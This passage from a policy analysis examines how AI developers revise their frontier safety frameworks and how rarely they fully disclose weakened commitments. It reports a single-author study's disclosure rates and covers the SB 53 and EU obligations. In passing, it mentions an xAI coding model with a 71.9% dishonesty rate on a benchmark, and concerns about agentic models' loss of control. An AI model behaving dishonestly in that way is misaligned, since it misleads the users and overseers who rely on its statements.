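However, the restored risks have the weakest rules in the new documents. OpenAI gives manipulation no tier and nuclear weapons no upper tier, and Anthropic calls its manipulation tiers nascent. The upper tiers OpenAI did write for weapons and cyberattacks mostly repeat its existing thresholds. OpenAI lowered the minimum for severe harm to 50 deaths but barely changed the wording of those thresholds, so a capability that could kill a hundred people is no more likely to meet them than before.

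Legal standards may also weaken voluntary promises. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. It wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", which require a yearly review.

Anthropic is a less certain example. Two months after it published the compliance framework, it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its list of capabilities under investigation, which included cyber operations. It also removed detailed plans for auditing its security, including sample-based checks of whether controls worked and tests by renowned experts. Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. That statement is vaguer, but the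 law now requires Anthropic to comply with it. Anthropic has not said that it dropped either subject because the compliance framework covered it.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is only partly true, because the law applies to that framework, and Anthropic had just placed its main commitments in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called voluntary. In February it openly withdrew the policy's promise to pause, but it removed the list that included cyber operations without mentioning the change.

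OpenAI made the same division in May. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 concerned misalignment safeguards that OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework. If a similar dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that its legal framework is the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not contain that promise. A regulator could answer that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, and that the newer one refers to the older for details of who approves a release. Nobody appears to have tested either argument in court.

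Keeping two documents does have an advantage, because a company's lawyers would advise it to promise less if every promise in a voluntary policy could lead to a penalty. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law, and OpenAI says much the same about the Preparedness Framework. This only works if the voluntary document goes further than the legal one. OpenAI's still does for the three risks the company tracks, but Anthropic's doesn't for cyberattacks, where the legal document has tiers and the voluntary policy has no threshold.

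On balance, the law has restored companies' duty to consider the risks they dropped and to tell a regulator fairly soon if they stop doing so. It has restored very few thresholds and, at OpenAI, no fixed consequence. This is roughly what to expect from a transparency law, which California's legislators chose over a stricter one. The European Code is more demanding, but whether companies do more depends on whether the AI Office accepts a framework with no tier for manipulation.

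### Enforcement so far

By the start of December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission seems to have taken public action against a developer over a framework revision. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) notes. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026. The AI Office may have raised objections privately, since it receives framework updates directly.

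xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 looks like the most obvious candidate for an inquiry. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it, including the loss of the numerical limit on dishonesty, and found no public explanation. If SB 53 applies to xAI, as its size suggests, the company should have published a justification by 30 July. It might reply that the changes do not amount to a material modification of the framework as a whole, but that would be hard to defend for a revision that removed a numerical condition for release. xAI also signed the European safety chapter, so it owed the AI Office a changelog, which it could have supplied without publishing it.

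A regulator could do little about most of the other revisions. Microsoft's brief mention of regulatory obligations could count as a reason, and Meta's changelog gives reasons for its main changes. A developer that weakens a threshold has complied with California law if it publishes the new text and explains the change within the deadline. A regulator would need a rule about how much risk is acceptable to object to the weaker threshold itself, and SB 53 doesn't set one.

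## How much of the change developers disclose

Zhu measured how much readers would miss if they relied on developers' own accounts of framework revisions instead of spending hours comparing the old and new texts line by line. Developers fully identified a little over a third of the material changes in their frameworks, indicated roughly where another third were, and didn't mention the remaining 30%. The 30% figure depends on how specific a mention has to be to count. Zhu also found that developers are vaguer about weakened commitments than about strengthened ones, but this finding depends heavily on one company.

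### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 43 texts include files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. Five developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had each published only one labelled version, which left seven with revisions to study.

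Those seven developers made 19 revisions, and the main analysis covers 12 of them. It leaves out five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, because readers can already see all the changes. It also leaves out two others, including the one in which Google DeepMind dropped self-replication.

Zhu compared the older and newer texts by their commitments, meaning statements in which the developer undertakes to do something, whether it writes "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the older text, Zhu recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the newer text counted as additions. The comparison produced 710 entries.

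The next question was whether somebody who had read only the developer's account would know that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu sorted the material changes into three groups:

- **Announced.** Meta stated in its changelog that "Do not release" had become "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, but not that the interval had doubled.
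- **Silent.** OpenAI weakened its promise of access for outside researchers and governments in 2025, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentions this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. It comes in a strict and a lenient form, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
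- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes in its 2025 revision. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. Its strict nondisclosure rate, which counts partly announced changes as undisclosed, is therefore 24/42, or 0.57. Its lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced changes, is 10/42, or 0.24.

The lenient rate is useful for readers who have both texts, because they can work out where to look from even a vague mention of a change. A journalist who has only the announcement learns little from reading that a threshold was "refined" without knowing whether it was raised or lowered, so the strict rate is more useful in that case.

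### The rates by developer

Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
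| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Microsoft has the worst disclosure rates, although its revision was the smallest of the eight. Naver, a South Korean internet company, fully announced only 7 of its 24 changes. Naver's figures are less certain than the others because only a summary of its 2024 text is public, so some commitments that look new in version 2.0 may have existed before.

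xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. This makes the totals look better than they should. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Longer explanations were not more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long, mostly on why the company was changing its approach, and it fully identifies only a third of the changes. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 in 358 words and disclosed its changes more completely than any other developer. Zhu suggests that listing more separate items helps, and developers that listed more did tend to disclose more completely (a rank correlation of −0.58). But Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items, and Microsoft has the worst strict rate in the table while Google DeepMind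 has the best. Eight revisions are too few to settle whether the number of items matters.

California's requirement that developers justify material changes has had no visible effect on the rates so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show that disclosure got worse.

### Developers are vaguer about weaker commitments

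Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework.

The three-quarters figure for weakenings excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta. If these are included, weakenings make up just under half of the total. About two in five of the older commitments went through a revision without any material change. The weakenings include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without those cases, the share is 70%.

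Simply counting the commitments added and removed treats them all as equal. A new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to stop training, so the overall change could be better or worse than the count indicates.

Under the strict reading, developers did not fully announce 70% of weakenings (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). They did not fully announce 74% of removals, the highest share for any type of change except relocated commitments, of which there were only a handful. The share not fully announced was higher for weakenings than for strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions.

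Under the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears (33% against 30%), so developers were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening. The difference was in how clearly they described the strengthenings and weakenings they did mention. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, so readers could learn that the definitions had changed but not that one of them no longer included a number.

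Google DeepMind accounts for most of the gap between the shares of strengthenings and weakenings that developers fully announced. Across its two revisions, it fully announced 11 of 17 strengthenings and none of 23 weakenings. Without those revisions, the shares would be 59% for strengthenings and 65% for weakenings. In Anthropic's rewrite, the shares differ by two percentage points, and OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, too few for a meaningful comparison. There is good evidence that Google DeepMind describes its strengthenings more clearly than its weakenings, but much weaker evidence that the whole industry does.

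Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations, without inferring a motive. The first, from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, is that nobody in a large organisation sees everything, so the people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and miss the rest. That would explain why changelogs have gaps, but not why they leave out what was loosened more often than what was added. The second is that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do, so they publicise what they add and keep quiet about what they loosen. Zhu thinks this explanation fits the pattern better, but allows that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new features.

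Developers did not fully announce 62% of their new commitments. This fits poorly with deliberate concealment, because a company trying to look good would have advertised them. Carelessness or a wish to keep announcements short probably explains much of the incomplete disclosure.

### Changes to the list of risks are easier to find

Disclosure also varies with the subject of the commitment. Developers did best at disclosing changes to the scope of evaluation, which includes the risks they test for. The strict rate for scope is 0.46, compared with 0.53 for the consequences of a test result, 0.60 for thresholds, 0.72 for test methods and 0.78 for governance, such as who approves a release. Zhu draws no conclusion from these differences, and the scope figure is rough because it comes from only 28 changes.

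Developers have reason to disclose that they are dropping a whole category, because people outside the company will notice and ask about it. OpenAI, for example, announced that it was dropping persuasion. There are exceptions, such as when Anthropic removed a list that included cyber operations and didn't mention the removal.

Thresholds have the lowest lenient rate of any subject, at 0.18, but their strict rate is close to the average. Developers usually disclose that a threshold has changed but often leave out how. Readers need that detail to tell whether a model that would have crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one.

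### How far to trust the numbers

*Silent Revision* is a preprint by a single author, Zhu, and no other person coded the changes. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and checked a sample of the rest. After three more runs by the same model, Zhu re-examined 249 entries where at least one run's results differed from the codes.

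As a further test, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Zhu measured their agreement with the study's codes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent. The latter scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

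Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether to code an entry as announced or partly announced, a distinction that determines the strict rate. The effect on the result seems small, though. On the same fifty entries, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 0.52 and 0.55, compared with 0.58 under the study's codes.

The lenient rate changed much more during the study. It fell from 53% to about 30% after the re-examination, mainly because Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. The documents were the same, but the judgement of how specific a passing mention must be to count had changed, so "30% silent" is best taken as one defensible answer among several.

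The models may also share blind spots, since they come from one family. Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the developers in the study, though the results for its two revisions are not unusually favorable. Zhu has published the entries with the quoted passages, so anyone can check a disputed entry against the original texts.

How the study counts changes could also affect these rates. If a company changes three related sentences and covers them with one line in its changelog, the study can record three partly announced changes where a reader would see one. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, treating a section as announced if the developer announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%, so even by this generous measure, about half of the changed sections contain no change that the developer fully announced.

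It is also unclear whether these rates are high, because the study has no comparison group. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) reports that internet platforms often change their terms with little or no direct notice to users. AI developers may be no worse than other technology companies at disclosing changes. But a safety framework has a different purpose from terms of service, because outsiders use it to judge whether the company is keeping its word.

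### What a score can miss

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks so far, by Stelling and colleagues, measures how good each text was when they read it, not how much of the change developers disclose. They marked each developer on each of 65 criteria, giving 780 marks in all, and included supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. Developers' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

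A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

| Area | Best practice combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, and perhaps least excusable there, because developers can borrow governance methods from other industries. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk. Developers also disclose less about their revisions to governance than about their revisions to any other subject.

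The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The scores date from 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since replaced the texts that were scored. Anthropic's top score of 34%, for example, does not apply to version 3.4 of its framework. Zhu recommends that assessors state which version they scored and score again after every revision.

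Stelling and colleagues examined revisions by two developers and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They pointed out that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework to new evidence or lowered its standards. If a company replaces a fixed test with the words "appropriate evaluations", for example, it may have learned that the test was useless or expected its next model to fail. The new wording would be the same in either case, so outsiders would need the company's reasons, and some evidence for them, to tell which was true.

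### The Midas Project's watch on unannounced edits

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, was collecting undisclosed changes before anyone had measured them. Its online log, Watchtower, lists changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

One of the Midas Project's early findings concerned commitments outside the safety frameworks. In early 2025 Anthropic deleted from its website several voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration in 2023, including pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias. It appears to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes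 Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. If so, the deletion changed nothing in practice, but readers could not have known that until the company responded.

The group also compares companies' actions with their written commitments. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a 71.9% dishonesty rate on MASK, a week after publishing its 50% limit in August 2025. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. xAI made this exception ten months before it removed the numerical limit from the text.

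Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it, and Google may have done all the testing it promised without publishing the results.

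In September 2026 the group claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its newest releases (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The Watchtower can catch an edit within days, faster than an academic study could. But it is a campaigning organisation's log of problems, so it can't show how often companies revise their policies openly. Zhu calls it the closest earlier effort on the subject but notes that it doesn't define a measure.

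### A list of every change

California and the European Code already require developers to explain their revisions. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a company can justify a revision well without identifying each commitment it has changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, raises its cyber threshold from five break-ins to ten and drops its month of outside testing. It could write: "We have recalibrated our cyber evaluations to reflect experience with recent models." That gives a reason of sorts, but nobody could tell from it what Alder had done. Under the proposal it would have to publish something like this:

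- Cyber threshold: raised from five break-ins to ten. Weaker.
- Outside testing before release: removed. Weaker.

Alder could still add its reasons, and they might be good ones. Readers would at least know which decisions it was defending.

Zhu writes that a redline would satisfy this duty "mechanically". Anthropic has published a redline for every revision since version 2.2 except version 3.0, and the study tests one in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic materially changed five of the 61 commitments in that revision, and the redline marks all five. The two written summaries Anthropic published with it omit one of these changes and mention another without giving its direction.

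But a redline does not show which changes matter. That one marks 15 passages, six of which are editorial, such as a new date. A redline also does not show the direction of each change, and Anthropic never stated the direction of two of the five changes anywhere. A redline alone would therefore not meet the duty as Zhu defines it, which includes disclosing the direction of each change.

Marking up a text also works best for small revisions. When a company rewrites its whole framework, as Anthropic did in version 3.0, a redline would show most of the old text struck out and most of the new text inserted, and readers would have to work out which new sentence had replaced which old one. A list of changes would be far more useful for such a rewrite. Of the two Anthropic revisions in the table, version 3.0 has the higher rates.

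Even a complete redline does not end arguments about openness. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its policy without openly acknowledging it, for example on protection against insiders. Anthropic had published a redline of that change but called the revision minor. It is unfair to charge the company with hiding the change, but fairer to say that it played the change down. If developers had to state whether each change strengthens or weakens their policy, Anthropic would have had to write "weaker" beside the footnote.

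A list of changes would still leave developers to judge which changes are material and whether each one tightens or loosens the framework. A company could call a looser threshold a clarification, or leave it off the list as immaterial. Some changes really are mixed, as the study's 54 cases show. A regulator would have to issue definitions, and Zhu's six kinds of material change would be a reasonable start, though careful readers would still sometimes disagree. Even so, an incomplete list would be easier to challenge than a vague paragraph, because a critic could point to the missing line.

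The effort of making the list is a weaker objection. One researcher, with the help of a language model, traced twelve revisions by seven companies, and a developer already knows what it meant to change. The old text would also need to remain available, and for Anthropic's compliance framework it has not. The European AI Office is better placed than the public to compare the texts because it receives every update from the Code's signatories. It could calculate the same rates for each company without waiting for a new law.
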